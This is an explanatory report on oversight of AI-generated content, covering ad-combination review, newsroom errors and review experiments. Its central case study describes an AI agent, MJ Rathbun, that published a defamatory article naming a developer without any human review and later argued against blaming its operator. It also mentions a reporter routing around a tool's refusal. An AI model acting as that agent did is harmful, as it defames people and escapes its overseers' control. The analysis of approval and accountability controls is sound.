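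An editor who spends 20 seconds on each of the 500 finished ads needs about two hours and 47 minutes. Checking the 25 parts for a minute each takes 25 minutes. Checking the parts is enough to catch spelling mistakes, images the company has no right to use and claims that are false wherever they appear.

Reviewing each headline, image and description separately doesn't catch claims that become false in combination. The editor approves the headline "Change it once a year" because it is true of the under-sink filter, but it is false beside any of the four jug images. With five possible descriptions, that makes 1 × 4 × 5 = 20 misleading ads, or 4% of the total. They may get more than 4% of the views, because the platform shows ads more often when people respond to them, and a filter that lasts a year is an attractive offer.

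The editor could find the problem by checking the 100 pairs of headlines and images, but it would be easier to run a separate campaign for each product. With five headlines for each product and the same five descriptions, the jug campaign has 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 combinations and the under-sink campaign has 5 × 6 × 5 = 150. The split halves the total number of combinations and prevents the once-a-year headline from appearing beside a jug.

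Now suppose that the platform writes one extra headline and makes an expanded version of each image. There are then 11 × 20 × 5 = 1,100 possible ads. Only the original 500 consist entirely of parts that the editor approved, so the other 600 contain something that nobody at the company has accepted. (Google can show several headlines in the same ad, so real totals can be much higher.)

Approval of each item, approval of a template or set of rules, and a general opt-out therefore leave very different amounts unread:

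| What the company agrees to | What it reads | What can run unread |
|---|---|---|
| Each finished ad | 500 ads | Nothing, unless the platform changes an ad later |
| Each part | 25 parts | Combinations of the parts, and anything the platform adds |
| A template or set of rules | The rules and some samples | Any ad that the platform judges to fit the rules |
| Whatever it has not opted out of | Possibly nothing | Any change that is still switched on |

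Approving a template works well when the parts that vary come from a checked list. 404 Media mocked personalised AI ads for Ticketmaster as one sentence with blanks for the team and the stadium. A company could approve a sentence like that once, then check the list of teams. If the AI fills the blank with a claim it generated, approving the template does little to check the finished ad.

An opt-out is the weakest of these because an advertiser who leaves a feature on may have considered it and agreed, or may never have seen the setting, as happened at REI. Version binding would solve part of this problem, since any change to an approved ad would send it back for review. Meta does roughly the opposite when it adds features to running ads. It planned to turn on product pages inside existing ads from 28 October 2026 unless the advertiser opted out, according to *Meta will turn on product browsing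 in existing ads on October 28* (Rijo, 2026).

### Why the platforms want fewer approvals

Meta justified that change with its own test of 117,700 advertisers, which found 3% more conversions (the purchases or other actions an advertiser is paying for). That gain is worth having across a large budget, but no advertiser could measure it alone. When Meta introduced its automated shopping campaigns in 2022, it offered to test up to 150 ad combinations automatically, more than most marketing teams could write, approve and compare by hand. It reported a 12% lower cost per purchase across 15 trials.

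A small business may have no designer, so the alternative to an AI-made background for a one-person shop may be a photograph taken on a kitchen table. Fortune (2023) reported Meta's claim that professional marketers who tested its tools also saved time, five hours or more a week. But an owner who works alone is also the only reviewer, and is less likely than an agency to know which menus to check.

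There is little independent evidence. For a month, Edge Marketing compared an ad with an AI-generated background to the original. The AI version produced five purchases and the original none, but twice as much was spent on the AI version. If both ads were equally effective for the same spending, the AI version would still get all five purchases about 13% of the time, since (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13. Harangi told Gray that the agency wouldn't draw a broad conclusion from the test.

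Ori Gold, who runs the agency Bench Media, sensibly trusts Meta to decide which approved ad to show to which person, but not yet to decide what a brand should say. A variation can attract more clicks while misleading the customer, so choosing ads by clicks may favour one that a reviewer should stop. Most of the faults Gold sees are undramatic, such as a crop that hides a disclaimer or new wording that changes the meaning of an offer.

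Bench's staff now routinely look for these. When they find one, they pause the ad, turn off the enhancement, restore the approved version and then check what Meta is actually showing. That last check takes time, and both Gold and David Halter of the advertising group Dentsu complain that the tools move work from production into review. A company that would not have reviewed its ads anyway loses no time to review, but it still risks running ads it didn't approve.

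### How far full automation has got

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta aimed to let brands fully automate ads by the end of 2026. According to Verdict's summary, a brand would supply a product image and a budget, and the AI would produce the rest, including video and text. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has described a system in which advertisers give Meta an objective and a bank account and the AI works out everything else.

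By December 2026 Meta had released tools for much of this. In June, Hale's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026) reported that advertisers would only need to provide context and guidance. In October Meta added AI agents to Ads Manager and extended its connections to outside AI tools, according to Engage's *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes a studio that makes versions of one video by changing its length, captions or ending.

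Companies can still write and approve their own ads, and Meta's developer guide still includes a step for previewing AI-generated material before activating it. The plan is closest to complete for advertisers who choose to hand over the work. It is unclear how many of them do so without reading the results.

### Who answers for a misleading ad

Under terms that took effect on 30 October 2026, advertisers are solely responsible for the edits Meta's AI makes to their ads (Rijo, 2026, *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*). Such terms can settle whether Meta or the advertiser bears a loss, but they don't decide whom a regulator pursues.

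In the UK, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) held the underwear brand Stripe & Stare primarily responsible for an ad even though Google's automated tools had produced it, according to the ASA's *AI and Deepfakes*. The ad, which the ASA found irresponsible, appeared on a gaming website and showed a model with an unbuttoned top. The complaint was about objectification, but the same advertising code covers misleading claims. A legal commentary published by Mondaq draws the same principle of advertiser responsibility from a ruling against the clothing brand Superdry, which could not substantiate an absolute environmental claim.

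"Primarily" allows for others to share the blame, but a company in Snag's position, which says it opted out of everything, would still be the first to be held responsible for the result.

Labelling an ad as AI-made is a poor defence if the ad is misleading. The UK has no blanket duty to disclose AI in advertising, and the EU's disclosure rule for AI-written text covers only text on matters of public interest, which excludes most advertising copy. A label rarely corrects a misleading message, according to RPC's *CAP issues guidance on use of AI in ads*, a law firm's account of advice from the body that writes the UK advertising code. The law firm Wiggin interprets the ASA's WiggyDog ruling similarly, saying that a label on AI-generated footage doesn't help if the real product doesn't look or behave as shown.

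The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive practices, which an advertiser can break without intending to deceive anyone. When the FTC announced a group of AI cases in September 2024, its chair said that existing law has no AI exemption. Those cases concerned companies that sold AI services or made claims about them, so they don't settle how the FTC would treat an advertiser if a platform altered its ad without permission.

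A much older FTC rule may matter more here. Since its 1972 Pfizer decision, the FTC has expected advertisers to have a reasonable basis for each factual claim before they publish it. The filter company can meet that standard for the 25 parts its editor checked against the manual, but not readily for a headline that Google writes overnight and the editor first sees in the next morning's report.

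## The MJ Rathbun agent: a post published with no review

In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking a software developer by name. The agent's operator later said they had not read it before it was published.

The target was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Most of the evidence comes from four blog posts, beginning with Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Shambaugh is a party to the dispute, but published the agent's activity data for others to check and set out the evidence against the explanation that seemed most likely.

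### From a closed proposal to an apology

The agent ran on OpenClaw under the name MJ Rathbun and had the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work. Outsiders propose changes to a GitHub project by opening a pull request, and a change takes effect only if a maintainer merges it. The agent's pull request replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three places. According to the agent's own measurements, this cut the running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%.

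Shambaugh closed it. The matplotlib project requires a human in the loop for new code, meaning someone who can show that they understand the change. The task was also labeled "Good first issue", as the software developer Willison (2026) noted. In a second post, Shambaugh explained that describing the task had taken longer than making the change would have, because the task was meant to help a new programmer learn. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth accepting from anyone.

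The agent logged its next steps in a blog post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). It searched GitHub for Shambaugh's earlier work and found that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speedup from him. It wrote an article contrasting this with its own closed pull request, published it and posted a link under the pull request. The first link had the wrong format, so it deleted that comment and posted another. According to the log, all of this took two hours, counting from when it submitted the code.

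The article, about 1,100 words long, was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It blamed the decision on insecurity and a fear of being replaced by AI. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. The agent later apologised under the pull request and on its blog, but the article stayed up and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

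*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) dates the pull request to 9 February, but Shambaugh's data suggest 10 February at the earliest. In those data, the pull request, the article and the apology all fall within a single 59-hour stretch of activity that began on a Tuesday evening. Shambaugh's data seem more reliable.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh, which made the false material harder to contain.

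### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. By then the agent had kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator didn't explain why.

Shambaugh's fourth post quotes the operator's statement at length. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the operator's own files. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator told it to set its own reminders to look for projects and answer comments. They also told it to blog often, so that they "could just read what it was doing" without getting messages.

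The public blog therefore also served as the operator's activity log. A private file would have given the operator the same information, but with the blog, they could discover a bad post only after it was public.

The agent sometimes reported that someone had commented on its work. The operator says they usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". Summer Yue's agent lost an instruction to wait for approval, but Rathbun's operator had told Rathbun not to ask. When Rathbun reported the angry reaction to its article, the operator replied, "you should act more professional".

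The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the article before it was published. Shambaugh quotes one sentence of the operator's statement as "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is presumably missing a "not".

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a plain text file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session and can edit. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not stand down when it was right. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" contained instructions not to be an asshole or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game."

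Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It doesn't tell the agent to attack critics, and it uses none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training. It also doesn't require approval for blog posts, and it tells the agent to try to work things out alone before asking questions. The rule against being an asshole might have prevented the article, but only if the model had judged that the article broke it.

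### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack or foresaw and approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These figures are personal judgments, not calculations.

The activity data are most useful against the last of these. In the third post, Shambaugh reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. The research and the two long posts also appeared faster than a person could have produced them by hand. The operator's statement also has curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight ones.

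But the data don't show whether the agent attacked Shambaugh unprompted or was told to. The operator could have sent a one-line instruction at any point in those 59 hours, and the activity on GitHub would have looked the same. Only the private messages between the operator and the agent could settle this, and Shambaugh doesn't have them. Daniel Feenberg made the same objection in a reader comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026): "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt."

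Some of the other evidence for autonomy depends on the operator's honesty. The agent's blog carried a copy of SOUL.md that matches the operator's, apart from a few missing lines at the end, but the operator could also post to that blog, so the match doesn't independently confirm that the file is genuine. A comment from the agent's account said that guidance came only after the incident, which fits the operator's story. But the comment's description of who had deployed the agent was confused, and Shambaugh advises against putting much weight on it.

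The agent's behaviour is better evidence. It apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble. The article also stayed online after the apology, which suggests nobody was paying much attention. On the other hand, the operator waited six days, gave what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology and never offered a name. There was also money to be made from the publicity, as someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story spreading. Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists probably created it.

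Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear whether a person or an AI wrote the combative lines in its file. Mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" look human, while other lines read like AI text. The operator says that they don't know when "Don't stand down" appeared, and that the agent had earlier spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agent may have picked up the attitude there and edited its own file, though the operator has a reason to prefer that explanation.

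Shambaugh's 75% estimate seems reasonable, though it relies heavily on an anonymous statement. Whether the operator ordered the attack matters for blame, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to supervise an agent. It matters less for the design of the workflow, because even an operator who ordered the article could have let the agent publish it without reading it.

### One set of credentials

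The case fails the first of the five questions for any approval step, since nobody had to act before publication. The operator could have stopped the article by withdrawing the agent's access beforehand or deleting the page afterwards, but did neither. Lack of knowledge was not much of an obstacle, because anyone who read the public discussion under the pull request could have seen that the article left out why matplotlib reserved the task for newcomers. Time shouldn't have been an obstacle either, because a blog post about a rejected code change can wait until the next day. There was no review for anyone to check, and no sign that the operator answered to anybody.

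The single missing control was a separation between writing and publishing. The agent could do both with the same credentials. According to Rathbun's log, one command selected the article's files, a second saved them as a new version, and a third sent them to GitHub Pages, which publishes files as a website. No step required another person's account.

The agent could propose changes to the charting library matplotlib but couldn't merge them without a maintainer's approval. It proposed three small edits, and Shambaugh, a maintainer, stopped them by closing the pull request. The agent didn't need anyone's approval to publish its accusation against him.

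The operator could have used the same arrangement for the blog. With a draft-only credential, the agent would have submitted each post as a pull request that only the operator's account could merge. The attack would have waited in a queue with Shambaugh's full name in the title, which even someone who reads only titles might have noticed. If the agent had shared a link to the published page, it would not have worked until the operator merged the post.

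This would not have stopped the agent from publishing elsewhere. It could also comment on GitHub, so it could have pasted all 1,100 words under the closed pull request. That would still have been less harmful, because maintainers can hide or delete comments in their own project but can't remove a page from someone else's site. A draft-only rule has to cover every place where the agent's credentials let it post.

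The credential also wouldn't have helped much if the operator had approved the article without reading it. Someone who usually answered "you respond, dont ask me" might well have clicked "merge" on everything, or given the agent the second account as well. The review would then have been nominal, and would only have delayed the article a little. The click would at least have recorded which account approved the text and when. If only the operator controlled that account, there would be much less dispute about whether a person was involved.

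### Why nobody answered for it

Shambaugh writes that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that finding out whose computer it runs on is impossible in practice. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), OpenClaw works with models from any company and stores its data on the user's own machine, without a central server. No company could therefore look up the operator in a customer list or switch the agent off centrally.

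The operator also moved the agent between models from several providers, so that no one company saw everything it was doing. A provider checking for misuse might have seen the request to write the article but not the search through Shambaugh's history, or the reverse.

GitHub had more control than the model providers because it hosted both the agent's account and its blog. It could have removed the article, but that would not have settled who was responsible for it. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record and asked the operator to shut the agent down. The account then became inactive.

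The agent's account posted a comment arguing against blaming the operator and asking what an operator can do to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note", meaning a line in its standing instructions. The operator could have taken away the agent's permission to publish.

Matplotlib's policy already prohibited autonomous agents. Soon afterwards, the agent's account opened a pull request at SymPy, a mathematics library whose policy was written on the assumption that a responsible human was using the AI tool. Manita and Amari quote a SymPy mailing list message warning that with an agent "no human will be held accountable". Manita proposed an amendment to SymPy's policy on 13 February. By 7 May SymPy had closed the proposal without adopting it, and the underlying issue was still open.

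In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) set out 20 questions for identifying arrangements in which nobody can be held accountable. Each question checks for one condition, and they found 17 of the 20 in OpenClaw, using this incident as one of their sources. In one of these conditions, the only identifiable actor was the agent, which had a human-sounding name and a public history. They argue that no amount of effort can produce accountability while such an arrangement lasts, because an AI system can't be sued or punished.

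That is convincing about the agent, but it doesn't show that nobody could have answered for the article. A person had set up the accounts, told the agent to blog and told it not to ask. Shambaugh didn't have that person's name. Nguyen and colleagues accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible, and Shambaugh proposes changes of this kind. AI agents would have to be identifiable and traceable to their owners, operators would be liable, and platforms would have to enforce these rules. The rules wouldn't require anyone to review a post before publication, but an operator who expected to answer for it would have a reason to read it first.

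## CNET, the Chicago Sun-Times and Ars Technica: errors that people did not stop

Rathbun's operator let an agent publish an article that no person had read. At the technology site CNET, the Chicago Sun-Times newspaper and the news site Ars Technica, people handled the text before publication, but errors still reached readers. CNET's editors reviewed the AI's drafts and missed arithmetic errors. The Sun-Times supplement included books that don't exist because each company behind it left the checking to another. Ars Technica published made-up quotations after everyone there depended on one reporter, who was ill, to get the quotations right.

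### CNET: reviewers who missed the errors

In November 2022, CNET's personal-finance team began using an AI tool to draft basic explainers. By January 2023 it had published 77 of them, about 1% of the site's output over the period, according to CNET. Editors generated an outline first, then expanded and edited the tool's draft. Sato reported in *CNET pauses publishing AI-written stories after disclosure controversy* that editors could also choose which websites the tool took its data from.

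The articles ran under the byline "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to hover over it to learn that AI was involved. When this caused an outcry, the editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, promised that an editor with "topical expertise" had reviewed, fact-checked and edited every story. Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) tested that promise on an article about compound interest, which Guglielmo's own post had highlighted, and found three mistakes:

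- The article claimed that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% would earn $10,300 in a year. It would earn $300.
- It claimed that a $25,000 car loan at 4% costs a flat $1,000 a year in interest. Borrowers pay interest only on what they still owe, so a five-year loan with monthly payments costs about $916 in the first year and $2,625 in total, not $5,000.
- It claimed that one-year certificates of deposit, a type of fixed-term savings account, pay compound interest only once. Futurism found one that compounds daily.

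CNET's staff found a fourth mistake while correcting these. According to the correction, which Vice reproduced, the article had confused two ways of stating an interest rate, only one of which accounts for compounding.

The editor had everything needed to catch these errors. Anyone who knows personal finance can see that $10,300 is wrong, and the editor could have disproved the car loan claim in a minute with a loan calculator.

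CNET then audited all 77 articles and reported that a small number needed substantial correction and several had minor problems, such as transposed digits or incomplete company names. It gave no total. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* put the total at 41 of the 77, or 53%.

Nobody outside CNET can calculate the editors' catch rate, because CNET didn't publish how many drafts were faulty when the editors received them. But Engadget's count sets an upper limit. If all 77 drafts were faulty and the editors completely fixed the 36 that later needed no correction, they caught 36 ÷ 77, or 47%. If only 60 were faulty, they caught 19 ÷ 60, or 32%. (This assumes that the tool made the errors and the editors didn't add any. It also counts an incomplete company name as heavily as a false claim about a loan.)

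The whole team published roughly seven to eleven AI explainers a week, depending on when in November the trial began. That rate doesn't support the deluge that Futurism suggested may have put the editors on autopilot, like safety drivers who lose focus in self-driving cars. The editors also seem to have done more than click "approve", since the company found that editing the tool's work took much longer than editing a staff writer's, according to Techdirt's *CNET Insiders Say Tech Outlet Softened Coverage To Please Advertisers*.

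Gizmodo argued more convincingly that editors can usually assume a person writing a basic explainer tried to get it right, but can't assume this about an AI. An editor who handles an AI draft as usual may therefore spend a long time on its structure and wording without asking whether each sentence is true.

Knowing how the tool tended to fail would have helped reviewers. A person who attended a meeting at Red Ventures, CNET's owner, told The Verge that the company was well aware that the tool copied text and made things up, as Futurism reported. But most staff knew very little about it, according to Sato, and some told The Verge that they couldn't always tell whether a colleague or the AI had written an article on their own site.

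CNET lacked a check of each claim. With one, an editor would have marked every figure and factual statement in the compound-interest article, recalculated the figures, and noted a source for the rest before approving it. A second person could then have seen which claims the editor had checked, whereas a byline shows only who was responsible. A record would also have helped with copied text. CNET reported that in a handful of stories, either the editor hadn't used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the copying. If the publishing software had required a saved result from the checker, CNET would have known which of these had happened in each story.

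CNET planned some of this, including automatic citations and links for data and quotations. In June 2023 it also adopted a policy that no story would be produced entirely by an AI tool, according to The Decoder (2023). That rule wouldn't have stopped the compound-interest article, because an editor had worked on it.

### The Sun-Times: a chain in which nobody reviewed

On Sunday 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times came with a 64-page supplement called "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer". It recommended 15 books by 15 real authors. Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* quotes a letter from the newspaper's chief executive, Melissa Bell, saying that ten of the titles and descriptions were false. One was *The Last Algorithm*, supposedly a thriller by Andy Weir about an AI that secretly influences world events.

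Besides the reading list, the supplement had an article on hammocks that quoted a University of Colorado professor whose research 404 Media couldn't find in the journal named as its source, according to Miller (2025), in *Sun-Times in AI flap*. The Philadelphia Inquirer had published a 56-page version of the supplement three days before the Sun-Times did.

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, produced much of the supplement. IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up* reports that Buscaglia started in February with a March deadline and didn't know which newspapers would use the work. Buscaglia considered checking the book site Goodreads or calling local bookshops, but asked a chatbot instead. In 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, Buscaglia said that missing the errors was inexcusable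 "because it's so obvious".

The articles went to King Features, a company owned by the publisher Hearst that sells comics, columns and supplements to newspapers. King Features said that it had a strict policy against using AI to create material and that the freelancer hadn't disclosed using it. Bauder (2025) reported in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing the work. A lack of time probably doesn't explain why the errors were missed, since at least six weeks passed between the March deadline and the first newspaper's edition.

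The Sun-Times's circulation department bought the supplement to save money, and the newsroom didn't know about it. Victor Lim, a vice-president at the newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said nobody there had reviewed it, 404 Media reported in *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. Lim said the company didn't usually review such inserts because they came from a newspaper publisher, "so we falsely made the assumption there would be an ...".

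The Inquirer's newsroom wasn't involved either, although the newspaper's name was on the cover, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). The Inquirer had bought comics, puzzles and other material from King Features for more than 40 years. That history is a good reason to trust the company to deliver on time, but it is little evidence of how carefully a supplier checks a list of books, because comics contain few facts.

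Each link in the chain had some reason to think that somebody else had done the checking:

| Who | What they had | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| The freelancer | A chatbot's list of books | The chatbot |
| King Features | Finished articles that didn't mention AI | The freelancer and, apparently, its own ban on AI |
| The newspapers | A finished supplement from a familiar supplier | Editing at King Features |
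| Readers | A supplement with the newspaper's name on it | The newspaper's usual standards |

Readers had the least reason to suspect a problem. Newspapers usually label syndicated material, but this cover carried only the Sun-Times name, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025). Still, the first effective review came from a reader, a book blogger who posted a photo of the list on Monday evening and pointed out that many of the titles were fake, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. The newspaper missed the post and issued its first statement the next morning.

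A small check would have caught the error. Someone who looked up three of the 15 titles at random would have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one fake, since the chance of picking three real ones was (5/15) × (4/14) × (3/13) ≈ 0.02. The five real books were the last five on the list, according to CBS News, so anyone who started at the top would have found a fake with the first title.

Belshaw quotes an essay by Dan Sinker, who blames the episode on a culture in which the writer, the editors, the business staff and even the readers didn't care. That may be a fair criticism of a supplement full of generic summer advice, but it doesn't explain the failure very well. The circulation department seems to have cared about quality, because it relied on a supplier it believed would edit to the newspaper's own standard. It didn't find out whether the supplier would. People who care can still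 let errors through if each believes that checking is someone else's job.

Guarding against this failure means making one named person responsible for the review and requiring evidence that it happened. The contract could require King Features to check every title, name and quotation, and to deliver a record of those checks with the pages. The newspaper could then look up a few items itself. If it found even one invented book, it would reject the whole supplement rather than just correct that line, because the record would no longer be credible.

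On 20 May the Sun-Times announced that it wouldn't charge subscribers for the edition and would remove the section from its digital version. It also promised to hold licensed editorial material to the same standards as its own work, to label that material, and to review its relationship with the supplier. By the time of Ragan's article, the policy was that the newspaper must clearly state where licensed material comes from, must not present it as the newsroom's work, and must have a new standards team review it with newsroom editors. King Features stopped working with Buscaglia, and the Inquirer said it was looking for better ways to vet supplements.

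It makes sense for the newspaper to do the final review, because it puts its name on the pages and sees them as readers will. But the review uses up some of the money the supplement was meant to save. At ten minutes a page, 64 pages take 10 hours and 40 minutes. An editor could spend most of that time on names, titles, quotations and health advice, and much less on lemonade recipes.

A general AI policy might not have helped. Chicago Public Media had circulated a draft to its staff that year but hadn't finished it. Ragan points out that even a finished policy for staff wouldn't have applied to work from an outside company.

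### Ars Technica: an author who was the only check

On Friday 13 February 2026, Ars Technica published an article about the AI agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer. The article attributed several quotations to Shambaugh's blog that did not appear there, including a prediction that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media looked for that sentence in the blog and didn't find it (*Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*). Shambaugh hadn't spoken to Ars Technica.

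Ars Technica took the article down that same Friday, according to 404 Media. MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* also describes a retraction notice that day, but TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal to two days later. On Sunday 15 February, the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a fuller statement, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026). Fisher called the quotations a "serious failure of our standards" and apologised. Fisher wrote that a review of recent work had found no other cases, so this one appeared to be isolated.

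Ars Technica already had a written policy that allowed AI-generated material only if the site clearly labelled it and presented it as a demonstration. "That rule is not optional, and it was not followed here," Fisher wrote.

The article had two bylines. One of the reporters, Benj Edwards, took full responsibility and said that the other, Kyle Orland, had no role in the error. Edwards had been working from bed with a fever and very little sleep, according to Harrison Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. By Edwards's account, the false quotations came about in four steps:

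1. Edwards gave Shambaugh's blog post to an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to extract exact quotations for an outline.
2. The tool refused, because the post described harassment and this conflicted with its content policy.
3. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and came away with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words.
4. Edwards put the paraphrase into the article as quotations without comparing it with the blog.

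Edwards called this an accident and insisted that the two reporters had written the article's text themselves. He had the most to lose, and Ars Technica didn't publish the findings of its internal review, but his account is plausible. A reporter who wanted to invent quotations would be taking a strange risk by attributing them to a public blog post that thousands of people were reading that week.

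An editor who received this article would have seen clean copy about a real event, person and blog, with quotations that fit what that person thought. The false quotations were paraphrases, which usually preserve meaning, so they didn't contradict the rest of the article. They might have read a little more stiffly, but people expect quotations to sound different from the text around them. Rereading the article wouldn't have exposed the error; an editor would have had to check the quotations against the original.

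The quotations were harder to catch than CNET's mistakes or the invented books. CNET's errors conflicted with arithmetic and common knowledge, and a search for *The Last Algorithm* would have raised doubts about whether Weir wrote it. But a search for Shambaugh's blog would have found it, which would have seemed to confirm the article.

Orland's position was much like an editor's. In a post about Fisher's note, Orland promised to keep following the rule on AI "to the best of my knowledge at the time a story is published", which is as much as a co-author who trusts a colleague's notes can honestly promise.

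The control here is to match every quotation to its source. Software can do most of this matching by searching the source for each passage in quotation marks and listing those it can't find, which takes seconds for a single blog post. Without such software, an editor can copy a few words from each quotation and search the source page for them.

The editor has to check quotations against the original source, which for an interview is the recording, rather than the reporter's notes. Edwards's notes presumably contained ChatGPT's paraphrase, so the quotations would have matched them. The editor should also save a copy of the source, because people revise their blogs, as Shambaugh did after the article came out. Some genuine quotations will fail the search because a reporter shortened them or the apostrophes differ, so a person has to look at those. Matching also doesn't detect accurate quotations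 that are misleading out of context.

Version binding wouldn't have stopped this article, because the false quotations were already in the copy when Edwards finished it.

On 27 February, Ars Technica's creative director, Aurich Lawson, announced that the internal review was complete and promised readers a guide to how the site uses AI. By 28 February, Edwards's page on the site described the reporter's job in the past tense, and Harrison Dupré confirmed the dismissal. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1392* lists the policy that Ars Technica later published.

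Dismissing a reporter doesn't give an editor a way to find the next false quotation, though it may make other reporters more careful. Edwards covered AI for a living and knew that models make things up, but still made the mistake while working on deadline with a fever. That is a good argument for having someone else check quotations against the source.

### AI use that the editor doesn't know about

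CNET's editors knew they were editing AI drafts. Editors at King Features and Ars Technica were not told that AI had been used, and both companies had rules that gave them reason to assume it hadn't. An editor of the Heat Index reading list could reasonably have worried about a misspelled name or a wrong publication date. But human writers rarely invent ten novels by well-known living authors, complete with plots, so an editor who believes a person compiled the list is unlikely to check whether the books exist.

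A ban on AI can therefore weaken review if editors assume that writers follow it. It can also discourage writers from disclosing that they used AI. Under King Features' policy, a freelancer who disclosed using a chatbot for the reading list would have been admitting to breaking the rules and might have lost the work.

A better arrangement is to require a short declaration with every article that states which tools the writer used and for what, including research, notes, translation and transcription as well as writing. Edwards could truthfully have stated that no AI wrote the article, so a declaration limited to writing would not have flagged the quotations. If he had also had to declare his research tools, an honest answer would have mentioned one for extracting quotations, and the editor would have known which sentences to check. A syndicator would have to pass these declarations on, because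 a newspaper two steps away from the writer has no other way to learn which tools were used.

But a declaration depends on the writer's honesty and memory. Buscaglia couldn't remember which chatbot had produced the list, and Edwards seems to have believed that the quotations were real. So editors still need to look up titles and check quotations against their sources, even when a writer declares no AI use. These checks take no longer for an article that a person wrote alone, and they also catch titles the writer misremembered and quotations the writer tidied up.

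## Experiments on how well people check AI drafts

The newsroom failures show that editors miss errors, but not how often. Researchers can measure the rate by planting errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch. In these experiments, people usually caught slips that were visible on the page but missed more than half of the errors that took knowledge or reasoning to find. Few of the experiments involved publishing, and most of the evidence comes from medicine, programming and online tasks for paid volunteers.

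### Company profiles at Accenture

The experiment closest to a draft-and-confirm workflow involved 140 research professionals at the consulting firm Accenture, according to Chakraborty (2024) in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*. Each had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* explains that they received a ChatGPT draft for each summary, could use as much of it as they liked, and could look up any source.

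One group saw the plain draft. Another saw orange highlighting on statements that might be false and, below the draft, a blue list of information from the prompt that the draft had left out. The third group saw both, plus purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt or reliable sources.

People with the plain draft found 17% of the omissions. Those with the orange and blue marks found 54%, and those with all three colours found 48%. The plain-draft group also missed 31% more errors on one summary and 10% more on the other. The orange and blue marks alone added no statistically significant time, but people with all three colours took 43% and 61% longer on the two summaries than people with the plain draft. The purple marks, which showed what was probably right, seem to have slowed people down without helping them find what was missing.

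Omissions are hard to notice because there is nothing on the page to look at. If the cartridge post leaves out that hard water shortens a filter's life, every sentence in it can still be true.

The article doesn't give the share of false statements each group caught, so we can't convert the 31% into a catch rate. The researchers also planted some errors without highlighting them, but give no separate result for these. That result would have been useful, since someone who relies on highlights may skim everything else. People did some of the highlighting, so a fully automatic tool might mark the wrong passages more often.

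All three groups gave nearly the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline, the MIT researcher who led the work, interprets this as overconfidence. The answers are consistent with that explanation, but also with people having improved only because the marks were in front of them, without learning anything they could use later.

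### Which errors people catch

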